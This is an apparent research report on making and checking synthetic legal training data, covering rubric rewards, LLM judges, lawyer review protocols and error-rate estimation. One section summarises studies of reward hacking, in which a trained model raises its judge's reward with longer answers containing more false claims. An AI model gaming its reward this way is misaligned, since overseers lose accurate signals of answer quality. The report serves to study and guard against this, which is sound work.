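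| Judge | No help | Own rubric | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.7 | 71.8 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 78.2 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 75.9 | 79.3 |

Writing a rubric made little difference to how four of the judges performed, but Kimi-K2.5 did almost nine points worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models wrote generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, which miss the legal issue. Kimi-K2.5 is an earlier version of the model that wrote Autodata's rubrics. The later version worked from a court opinion and had much more detailed instructions, so its rubrics may be better. Part of the gain from reference answers arises because the annotators had used the same references to decide what a good answer contains.

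A poor rubric can be worse than none outside law too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a result in which naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a general test of LLM judges from 55.6% to 42.9%. Gunjal and colleagues found that using one fixed list of criteria for all questions as a reward did worse than using criteria written for each question. This is a reason to add question-specific criteria to any general framework for legal quality, such as LexReward by Cai and colleagues.

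### How models exploit a rubric

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. Mahmoud and colleagues studied two ways this happens with rubrics. The judge can credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the judge can be right but the rubric leaves out something important.

The study trained a small model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. At regular intervals, three leading models from different companies rechecked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The table shows the share that all three rejected.

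| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% later | 63% at first, 75% later |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off, so a developer who watches only the training reward would not know when to stop. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it improved until the end of training.

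In 36% of the wrong credits, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35% the judge credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. Legal criteria are prone to all three errors. For example, "Finds that the landlord missed the deadline and acted in bad faith" has two parts, and a judge may give full credit to an answer that meets only the first. Splitting such criteria helps prevent this, which is why both PRBench and Autodata require one test per criterion.

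A better judge does not fix an incomplete rubric. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS 120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

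Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults or being verifiably correct. In response, the model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. All the weights in their data were positive, as in the rubrics that Autodata's optimiser selected for computer science. The evidence is correlational, and all the judgments came from models.

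Training with rubric rewards can raise scores without making answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on instruction following, with expert-checked criteria, in which scores rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and answers became a third shorter. But the largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, and some factual criteria remained unmet.

It is also unclear how much simply adding negative criteria would help. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the negative criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes to penalise. It would be better to base negative criteria on mistakes the model has actually made. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes a similar approach. It looks for poor answers that earn full reward and adds the missing check to the rubric.

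These results also affect how to read Autodata's scores, because PRBench is itself a rubric test and a model can do better on it by covering more points. PRBench's negative criteria limit this effect, and Autodata's model kept its lead under a second formula that gives explicit credit for avoiding faults. With GPT-5 grading, it scored 0.482 under that formula, against 0.446 for the large model and 0.422 for the model trained on first drafts. Having lawyers compare the answers without a rubric would be a stronger test, but Kulikov and colleagues report no such comparison.

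### Using several judges during training

The choice of judge matters even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used five different judges to train the same small model on the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. HealthBench scores after training ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before.

Averaging two judges did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone led to a score of 0.296 and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone to 0.338, while their average led to 0.307. Liu and colleagues got better results by giving more weight to a confident judge and ignoring answers on which the judges disagreed strongly. They measured confidence from the probabilities that a judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5:

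$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{Var}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the rating under those probabilities. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 has a confidence of 1. One that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has an average rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a confidence of 0.2. The two judges' weighted rating is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.2) / 1.2, or 3.83, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

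| Judges and method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

The best result depends heavily on how far two models' scores must differ before an answer is dropped. On a sample of 1,000 questions, dropping answers on which Gemini and DeepSeek differed by more than 30% of the scale raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330. Thresholds of 15%, 25% and 35% all lowered it, to between 0.251 and 0.301. Liu and colleagues chose the 30% threshold on questions from the same benchmark as the final test, so 0.364 may be somewhat optimistic. On a science test, the lead over the best single judge was only 0.412 to 0.406 and was not statistically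 significant.

They also warn that dropping disputed answers may discard cases in which one judge saw a safety problem that the others missed. In law, the same rule could remove sound arguments for a minority position. Dropping a disputed answer at least avoids the risk of training the model on a false one, and a developer could have a lawyer review a sample of the disputed answers.

Adding judges cannot correct a false criterion. If the rubric wrongly states that a late list proves bad faith, competent judges will apply it confidently, agree with each other, and reward the mistake.

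## Have lawyers review the data

A person needs about 15 minutes to check one legal item properly. Experts took about 12 minutes to grade each LEXAM answer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students took 14.1 minutes to check each debt-collection file, about 55 pages long, against a list of legal requirements. At that pace, reading 100,000 training examples once would take more than 23,000 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work. Short question-answer pairs would take less time, but two people should read each item.

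Figures for reviewers' pay are harder to find than figures for their reading time. In an experiment on the same kind of file, Worledge and colleagues gave law students a $100 gift card and dinner for a four-hour session. The gift card works out to $25 an hour, or about $6 for a 14-minute reading. Practising lawyers would cost more.

Lawyers can therefore read only a small part of the data, and their time is best used on work that improves how the rest is handled. They can define good and bad examples for the prompts given to LLM judges. They can also read a random sample of what each filter kept and discarded, to estimate the false acceptance and false rejection rates that many of the pipelines above lack. Finally, they can judge the items on which the filters disagree. The developer has to keep these disputed items separate from the random sample, because they contain more errors than the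 rest and would make the whole set look worse than it is.

### A model for coding legal answers by hand

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) graded how three commercial legal research tools and GPT-4 answered 202 legal questions. In spring 2024, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions and GPT-4 on 43%. Those results are now out of date, but the grading method is still worth copying because it relies on written definitions that someone else can apply.

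Every answer gets a label for correctness, and a correct answer also gets one for groundedness, which concerns its sources. These are the definitions, with examples for the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Factually right and relevant | It does |
| Incorrect | Contains any false statement, whether or not it matters to the answer | It does not |
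| Refusal | Declines to answer, or answers something else | "I cannot answer that question" |
| Grounded | Key statements cite legal sources that support them and apply | It does, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| Misgrounded | Key statements cite a source that doesn't support them | It does, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* |
| Ungrounded | Key statements cite nothing | It does, with no citation |

A hallucination is then any answer that is incorrect or misgrounded. Liu and colleagues used a narrower definition that left out real cases cited for the wrong point, so the two studies' hallucination rates are not comparable.

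The instructions also cover borderline cases. An answer that makes two important statements and cites one source after the second is grounded only if the source supports both. A citation to a document that cites the right authority counts as support. If one statement has no source and another has a false one, the answer gets the more serious label, misgrounded.

One of three coders graded each answer. A fourth then graded a random sample of 48 using only the written instructions, without seeing the first grades or talking to the other coders. The fourth coder agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of the sample (41 of 48), and Cohen's kappa was 0.77. With only 48 answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 93%. The LEXAM experts, who gave scores from 0 to 10, agreed less closely, probably because defined categories are easier to agree on than points on a scale,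 though the two measures of agreement are not strictly comparable.

A developer of training data would need to grade omissions more strictly than Magesh and colleagues, who count an answer as correct if it contains nothing false, even if it leaves out something relevant. Their standard is reasonable for a research tool whose user will read further, but a model trained on answers that leave out exceptions learns to leave them out too.

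Second, the coder stops at the first serious fault. The invented answer about the landlord's deposit is incorrect because it treats lateness as bad faith, so it never gets a groundedness label, and the record would not show that it also cites a case that doesn't exist. Without that information, the developer can't tell whether the citation filter should have caught the answer. It is better to record each kind of fault separately:

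| Question for the reader | Entry for the landlord answer |
|---|---|
| Does every cited authority exist? | No, line 8 |
| Do the sources support each legal claim? | No, lines 7, 8 and 10 |
| Does each step follow from the rules and facts? | No, lines 7 and 9 |
| Is anything decisive missing? | Yes, evidence of bad faith |
| Is the conclusion right? | No |

### What reviewers miss

Lawyers who review the data can also make mistakes. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in legal work, Williams (2026) finds that courts and bar associations treat careful human review as sufficient protection, although no body of evidence shows how often it catches legal AI's errors.

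The experiment by Worledge and colleagues is a partial exception. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt-collection files with or without an AI assistant. Both groups had 80 minutes of training, a checklist of requirements and up to ten minutes per file. The table shows how many defects each group found in its 204 reviews, calculated from the published rates.

| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
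|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Request no higher than the original claim | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |

Students working alone missed a quarter of the defects. Only about a third of the requirements they rejected were actually defective, compared with about half for students with the assistant. The website marked anything unfinished as satisfied, so they may have missed some defects because they ran out of time. Some students read the same files. Worledge and colleagues also note that the large gain in the third row reflects only one or two cases.

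Professionals under more time pressure may do worse. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court that handles these files spend about four minutes on each. The court ultimately granted every request in a random sample, including six with a defect that should have prevented judgment.

These defects were in documents that people had filed, so the study doesn't show how well lawyers find errors in a model's legal writing. It does show that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly.

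Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes. Twenty-seven of them rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that they rated correctly:

| Readers | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
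|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the best readers still lost nearly 37 percentage points. The researchers simulated the product and chose its error rate, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital, let alone to law.

The two experiments' results probably differ partly because the legal advice was easier to check. The legal assistant quoted the file and linked to the page, whereas the radiologists received only a category for an image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. It adds that explanations don't reliably prevent this and can increase trust in wrong advice. This is a reason to hide an LLM judge's explanation from the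 reviewer, especially since most of the errors that GPT-5 missed in Verma's study came with an invented confirmation.

Some errors are hard to find even without misleading advice. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders say misleading summaries and wrong interpretations are harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One had seen legal research tools cite real cases for principles that the cases don't contain. Omissions are even harder to detect because, as Williams points out, nothing in a text indicates which controlling case it left out, so a reviewer has to redo the research to find it.

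Apart from the review by Prior and colleagues, lawyers have published few audits of synthetic legal data. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports a related test. Experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a tool that answers from documents its user supplies. Even with relevant briefs, 66% of its answers had problems, such as invented citations, wrong references and failure to address the finer legal context. These were answers to working lawyers' questions, so 66% is not an estimate for a training set, but it suggests that a lawyer may object to many answers generated from source documents.

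### Court filings with invented cases

Court records show that review often misses errors, even ones that a free lookup would catch. The database that Hicks cites contains more than 2,000 decisions. Most involve people representing themselves, but over 800 involve licensed lawyers. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, and the number rose every year.

We can't calculate a miss rate from these counts because nobody records how many AI drafts contained invented cases or how many of those a reviewer corrected before filing. The counts also leave out invented cases that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. The rise could come from wider use of AI, less careful lawyers or more suspicious judges.

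Most of these records also don't show whether a reviewer read the draft and missed the error or never checked it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with invented material. A data team could have the same problem if it only asks reviewers to tick a box marked "verified".

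### A review protocol

The following procedure addresses these weaknesses. No study has tested all of it together on legal training data.

1. **Write the definitions and try them out.** A lawyer drafts them with examples of borderline cases, and someone who didn't help write them applies them to a few dozen items. If the two disagree often, the definitions need more work. Worledge and colleagues revised theirs over several rounds with judges and court attorneys.
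2. **Put the source beside the item.** The reader sees the question, the answer and the full source passage with its date, and can open anything else the answer cites. Highlighting may speed up the reading. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighted passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone helped with neither.
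3. **Have two lawyers read each item blind.** Neither sees the other's labels, the filters' verdicts or the name of the generating model. If each catches 75% of the faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about 6%. In practice they will tend to miss the same difficult faults, so the true figure will be higher.
4. **Send differences to a third lawyer.** Worledge and colleagues instead collected three readings of every file and used the majority label. If two readers agree on 85% of items, calling in the third only for the rest cuts the number of readings by 28%. The third lawyer should also be able to mark a question as open. In the Thai study the examiners split two to one over a gap in the grading rules, and a majority vote would have hidden that.
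5. **Mix in seeded errors.** The share that each reader catches gives an estimate of that reader's recall. The seeds should include subtle faults, such as a missing condition or a real case cited for the wrong point, because a reader who catches only invented cases adds little to a lookup. The developer must remove the seeded items before training.
6. **Record the time spent on each item.** If a reader approves a long answer in 40 seconds, another lawyer should read it again. Times also show when readers tire and what the next batch will cost. They need comparing with the length of the answer, since a longer answer has more claims to check.

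To find omissions, one of the two lawyers can use the sources to answer a small share of the questions before seeing the generated answers. This takes much longer, but it is the only step that doesn't start from what the model included.

The first seeded errors should come early. The radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, and a reviewer who starts with a long run of good items may come to trust the data in the same way. A survey of 380 Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) is consistent with this: students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. But students who check more will also find more fabrications, so the survey can't show whether finding them led students to check more.

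### Send lawyers the items on which models disagree

A developer can use a random sample to measure how well the filters work, but most of the items in it will be sound. To find more errors per hour, the developer can have several models label every item and send lawyers the items on which the models disagree. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025), three models voted on each label in Chinese language data, and people reviewed the labels that the majority rejected.

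The most detailed figures come from online shopping. In the Amazon study *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) generated 12,726 product descriptions, each with a statement about the product, such as that its colour is silver. The generator also labelled each statement as correct, incorrect or unknown from the description. Seven models then voted on each label using three prompts each, for a total of 21 votes per product.

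The generator's label was kept for the 11,310 products where the majority matched it. An expert decided the label for the other 1,416 (11%) and found the generator wrong on about two-thirds of them. By the study's estimate, this process reduced the share of wrong labels from 9.5% to 2.1%. Discarding every disputed item would have cost less, but about a third of the discarded labels would have been right.

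The size of the majority was a good guide to whether it was right:

| Share of the 21 votes for the winning label | Products | Majority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 172 | 65.1% |
| 50–70% | 1,198 | 79.5% |
| 70–85% | 1,398 | 91.1% |
| Over 85% | 9,958 | 98.8% |
| All 21 (also counted in the row above) | 4,612 | 100% |

The 100% figure was guaranteed, because every unanimous vote matched the generator's label and the study counted matching labels as correct. The useful evidence is an audit in which an expert checked 100 of the unanimous items and overturned none. That is a strong result, although a true error rate of up to about 3% could still produce it. The same expert overturned 12 of 300 labels on which most votes, but not all, matched the generator.

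The 21 votes cost about two cents per product, compared with roughly $6 for one reading at the law students' rate. Scarinci and colleagues calculate that the votes were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. Three votes from different model families were right 91.8% of the time on average, while three prompts to a single model averaged 89.9%.

Law is a harder case for this method. A product description contains everything needed to judge the label, and two experts who labelled the same 400 products agreed on 98.8% of them. A legal answer can depend on an exception, an amendment or a later judgment that none of the models has seen. All of them may then approve the same wrong answer, and no lawyer will read it. The German divorce item is an example of this. Models can also take the same side on an open question, as nearly all the judges in the Thai study did.

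Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 legal examples are bad. Lawyers review only the 1,500 examples on which the models disagree, of which 600 are bad, and judge them all correctly. They still miss the other 400 bad examples, which make up 4.7% of the 8,500 on which the models agree. If the lawyers also reviewed a random sample of 300 from those 8,500, they would find about 14 bad examples.

Agreement among models is more trustworthy when the only question is whether a supplied opinion supports a claim. That task resembles Amazon's, and the seven models in PARCEL were rarely all wrong together. Agreement is less trustworthy for conclusions, so the developer should also send lawyers some conclusions on which every model agreed, chosen partly at random and partly because the law has recently changed or a court has dissented. Mixing these with the disputed items, without marking which is which, also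 keeps the lawyers from expecting an error in everything they read.

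## Estimate how many errors remain

The error rate after filtering depends on the filter's recall, how many good items it discards, and how many bad items there were to begin with. For example, a batch of 10,000 legal claims might start with 1,000 bad ones.

### From a filter's error rates to the errors left

Two sets of published rates give very different results for this batch. In PARCEL, the benchmark from *When Citations Mislead?*, seven models on average accepted 15.4% of claims that the court opinion did not address and rejected 2.2% of supported ones. In Verma's test on court opinions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning accepted 40.2% of citations to the wrong page and rejected 13.1% of sound ones. The table shows results for the batch using the PARCEL rates (support filter) and Verma's rates (page filter).

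| | Support filter | Page filter |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims kept | 154 | 402 |
| Good claims discarded | 198 | 1,179 |
| Good claims kept | 8,802 | 7,821 |
| All claims kept | 8,956 | 8,223 |
| Residual error rate | 1.7% | 4.9% |

This estimate assumes that all 1,000 bad claims are of the kind the filter was tested on. If the source contradicted the claims rather than failing to address them, PARCEL's models would let through only 4.3%, and the residual rate would be about 0.5%. The choice of model matters as much, since Gemini 3 Flash alone would keep 37 of the claims that the source doesn't address, for a residual rate of about 0.4%.

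In general, if $\pi$ is the share of bad claims before filtering, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false rejection rate, the residual error rate is

$$e = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Medical testing uses the same arithmetic. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines the negative predictive value as the probability that a sample with a negative test is free of the disease. The residual error rate is one minus that value.

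The starting share $\pi$, known as the base rate, has a large effect:

| Bad claims before filtering | Left by the support filter | Left by the page filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 6.3% | 16.5% |

A residual rate from one dataset therefore doesn't carry over to another, even if the filter makes exactly the same mistakes on both.

### From claims to whole answers

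A model trains on whole answers, and an answer contains several claims. If 1.7% of claims are bad and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with eight claims contains at least one bad one is $1 - 0.983^8$, or about 13%. At the page filter's 4.9% rate, the chance is about 33%.

If the developer discards every answer in which the support filter flags a claim, the share of eight-claim answers that contain a bad claim falls from 57% to 13%. But only 41% of the answers remain, and the filter removes about 16% of the fully sound ones.

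Errors in real answers tend to cluster, because a model that misreads a statute in one sentence often builds on the misreading in the next. For a given number of errors, clustering lowers the share of answers that contain any. The average eight-claim answer has about 0.14 bad claims after the support filter, so if answers with errors have two bad claims each on average, only 7% of answers contain an error. A developer who reports an error rate should therefore say whether it is per claim or per answer.

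### Estimate the true error rate from the flagged rate

In practice, the developer doesn't know the base rate and sees only how many claims the filter flags. The flagged rate can be far from the base rate. Suppose two batches each contain 10% bad claims. The support filter flags 846 bad claims and 198 good ones, or 10.44% of its batch. The page filter flags 598 bad claims and 1,179 good ones, or 17.77%.

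Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for use in medical screening. The flagged share $p$ consists of bad claims that the filter caught and good claims that it flagged by mistake:

$$p = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the true share of bad claims gives

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

For the support filter, this is (0.1044 − 0.022) / (0.846 − 0.022), or 10%. For the page filter, it is (0.1777 − 0.131) / (0.598 − 0.131), also 10%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when $r$ equals $f$. In that case, the filter flags good and bad claims equally often, so its flags carry no information about the error rate.

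Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to LLM judges and add a margin of error. People label a sample of claims, and the developer uses it to estimate the filter's recall and false rejection rate. If the sample has $m_b$ bad and $m_g$ good claims and the batch has $n$ claims, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{r-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\pi^2 r(1-r)}{m_b} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 f(1-f)}{m_g}}$$

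With 100 labelled claims of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the support filter and 13 for the page filter. A margin of 13 points makes an estimate of 10% useless. Lee and colleagues' method would put most of the 200 labels on good claims here, but that still leaves a margin of about 11 points.

For comparison, reading 200 random claims from the unfiltered batch and counting the bad ones gives a margin of error of about 4 points. Lee and colleagues likewise find that a judge-based estimate beats a purely human one only under some conditions. Finding 100 bad claims is also a problem. If 10% of the claims in a batch are bad, people would have to label about 1,000 at random to find that many, and by then they would know the error rate quite well without a correction.

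The correction saves labour mainly when the developer reuses the filter's error rates for many batches, which is risky. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the share of bad claims changes, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an item is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the verdict also depends on which model wrote the answer. The measure was $r - f$, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. These are the values for two judges on answers to exam-style questions:

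| Subject | Judge | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one model's answers produced a comparison that favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler shows that the error from any such mismatch grows in proportion to 1/J, so it is largest for weak judges.

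When errors are rare, the estimate is sensitive to changes in the filter's error rates, even if the filter is good. Suppose that a new generating model writes longer sentences, and the support filter now rejects 5% of good claims instead of 2.2%. If 10% of the claims are bad, the filter flags 12.96% of the batch, and a developer who still uses the old rate would estimate that 13% are bad. With a larger change, the formula can give a negative error rate, as it would if the page filter flagged only 10% of a batch. A negative result is a clear sign that the old rates no longer apply.

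### Audit what the filter kept

Lawyers can estimate the remaining error rate directly by reading a random sample of the items the filter kept, without assuming anything about recall, the base rate or the kind of error.

If they find no errors, the developer can apply the rule of three: with 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 3 divided by the number of items read. The rule follows from simple probability. If 1% of the items were bad, the chance of reading 300 and meeting none would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. At the 15 minutes per item estimated earlier, with two lawyers reading each one, the cost rises quickly:

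| Random items with no errors | Error rate is below about | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 50 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 150 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 500 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 hours |

If 1.7% of the claims in the example batch are still wrong, an audit sample of 300 would contain about five errors on average, and the chance of it containing none is about half a percent. Finding five errors in the sample would put the true error rate between about 0.5% and 4%.

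Lawyers miss errors too. If they catch only 75%, as the unaided law students did with the debt-collection files, finding no errors in 300 items shows only that the error rate is below about 1.3%. This bound also assumes that the items are independent. Three hundred claims from 38 answers are weaker evidence than 300 claims from 300 answers, because claims in the same answer often share a mistake.

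Together with a sample of the discarded items, the audit also gives a rough estimate of the filter's recall on the errors the generating model actually makes. Even if the developer knew that the support filter had caught exactly 846 bad claims, five errors in a sample of 300 kept claims would be compatible with a recall of anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The same sample gives a more precise estimate of the residual error rate, which matters more for training.

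### Why two filters' miss rates don't multiply

Suppose that a second filter checks what the support filter kept, and it also misses 15.4% of bad claims. Multiplying the rates suggests that only 2.4% of the bad claims, or 24 of the 1,000, get past both. This is right only if the filters' mistakes are unrelated. If each filter misses a share $m$ of bad claims and the correlation between their misses is $\phi$, the share that both miss is

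$$m^2 + \phi\, m(1-m)$$

With a correlation of 0.4 between the two filters' misses, 76 bad claims get past both, about three times as many as you would get by multiplying their miss rates. The second filter catches 84.6% of all bad claims but only about 51% of those the first one missed.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for models that judge from memory. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true claims from a fact-checking dataset and changed a number in 300 of them and a name in another 300. Three small models then judged the altered claims without a source. Their misses had an average correlation of 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. To exclude claims that were too hard, Zhou and Lin then kept only those that GPT-4o could recognise as false. All three models accepted the same 15.9% of the remaining altered numbers, three times the share expected from their individual miss rates,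 and the same 3.1% of the remaining altered names, 18 times the expected share.

When the same three models saw a trusted source, they never all accepted the same false claim. This also held for 190 false scientific claims, 10 of which all three had accepted from memory. A panel of three larger models did worse from memory, unanimously accepting 21 of the 190. Giving a judge the source passage is therefore likely to help more than adding another judge without the passage.

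Giving models the source doesn't make their errors independent, however. PARCEL's seven models all had the full opinion, and on 290 of the 3,396 claims at least three models were wrong. If their errors had been independent, there would have been about 51 such claims.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that leading models share errors especially often. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models were much less accurate but were worth about 3.5 votes. Combining the two kinds of model gave more independent votes but not always better results. On one dataset, a panel of six leading and five open-weight models was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading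 models alone. On another dataset, the larger panel was right on 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the three.

Adding more judges can't make up for correlated errors either. In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. At that panel's average correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

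To measure how many errors get past two filters, a developer should run both on the same labelled bad items and count the items that both miss. Testing each filter separately can't provide that number.

### Faults in published reports

Papers on synthetic data sometimes present agreement between two models as evidence that a filter works. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training data for AI agents that hand parts of a task to other agents and decide which files and tools those agents may use. The model GLM-5.2 generated 4,413 examples and judged them itself, and 2,871 passed. To validate GLM-5.2's judgments, the paper compared them with GPT-6 Sol's on 100 random examples, and the two models agreed on 91%.

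*From Procedures to Permissions* correctly describes this as a test of how much the choice of judge matters, but concludes that the result supports LLM verification as a practical filter, although no person labelled the examples for this check. The models disagreed on nine examples, and one of them must have been wrong each time, so they made at least nine mistakes between them. The comparison sets no upper limit, because both models could be wrong on any of the other 91. Having people label those 100 examples would have given a rough estimate of both models' error rates.

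A filter's recall can also look better than it is when reported alone. In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to clean test question-answer pairs about two technical manuals. The model rated each pair from 1 to 10, and they discarded every pair rated below 10. Separately, three experts read 50 pairs from each manual and found 24 of the 100 ill-formed, meaning vague, incomplete or unclear without their context. The filter had removed about 71% of those 24.

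With only 24 ill-formed pairs, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Bhushan and colleagues also don't report how many good pairs the filter discarded or how many bad ones remained, but rough estimates follow from their totals:

| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 425 | 2,269 |
| Pairs after filtering | 313 | 1,554 |
| Ill-formed before filtering, from the experts' sample | 18% | 30% |
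| Ill-formed after filtering, estimated | 7% | 13% |
| Good pairs discarded, estimated | 17% | 15% |

The filter improved both sets, but about one in eight of the remaining pairs from the second manual was probably still ill-formed. These figures don't measure wrong answers, because the experts' definition of ill-formed doesn't include a clear question with a false answer.

Counting each judge's vote as a separate observation makes a result look more certain than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives an example in which ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of answers. The difference was statistically significant when the test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but not when it treated each pair as one observation. In repeated samples of one type of question, the two tests disagreed in this way 28% of the time. Likewise, the sample size for a filter's error rate is the number of items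 that people labelled, regardless of how many models voted on each.

### Why seeded errors can be easier or harder than natural ones

The recall that a developer measures on seeded errors depends heavily on which errors they choose. Zhou and Lin used the same three small models on several kinds of false claim, again without a source:

| Kind of false claim | Share that the majority accepted |
|---|---|
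| True claim with a changed number | 42.7% |
| True claim with a changed name | 11.9% |
| False common-sense claim from an existing benchmark | 2.9% |
| Claim that contradicts itself | 1.3% |

This panel would let through 427 of every 1,000 bad claims of one kind, but only 13 of every 1,000 of another. If one-fifth of a developer's real errors were wrong numbers and four-fifths were wrong names, the panel would miss about 18% of them. If those proportions were reversed, it would miss about 37%.

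Seeded errors are often easier to catch than natural ones because they don't fit their surroundings. A case swapped in at random usually concerns a different subject, which is why Verma's models caught nearly all such swaps. A model's own mistakes tend to fit the argument, and a judge model with similar training may accept them because it is prone to the same mistakes. Testing the judge model on random errors doesn't reveal this shared weakness.

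Other seeded errors, such as Verma's wrong pages, are harder to catch than most natural ones. A model that writes from memory will also make cruder mistakes, such as inventing a case, so a filter could do better on real data than on the test.

In a pilot, Verma had a language model write the errors, but gave this up because the model often changed text that belonged to a different citation or introduced unrelated faults. Those examples no longer tested what they were meant to test.

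Whether a source helps also depends on the kind of error. With a trusted source in the prompt, Zhou and Lin's panel caught every changed number and name, but it accepted 42 of 300 claims that contradicted themselves. Working from memory, it accepted only 4. The models had apparently compared each claim with the source without checking whether the claim made sense. A developer who tested only changed numbers and names would have concluded that the panel made no mistakes when it had a source.

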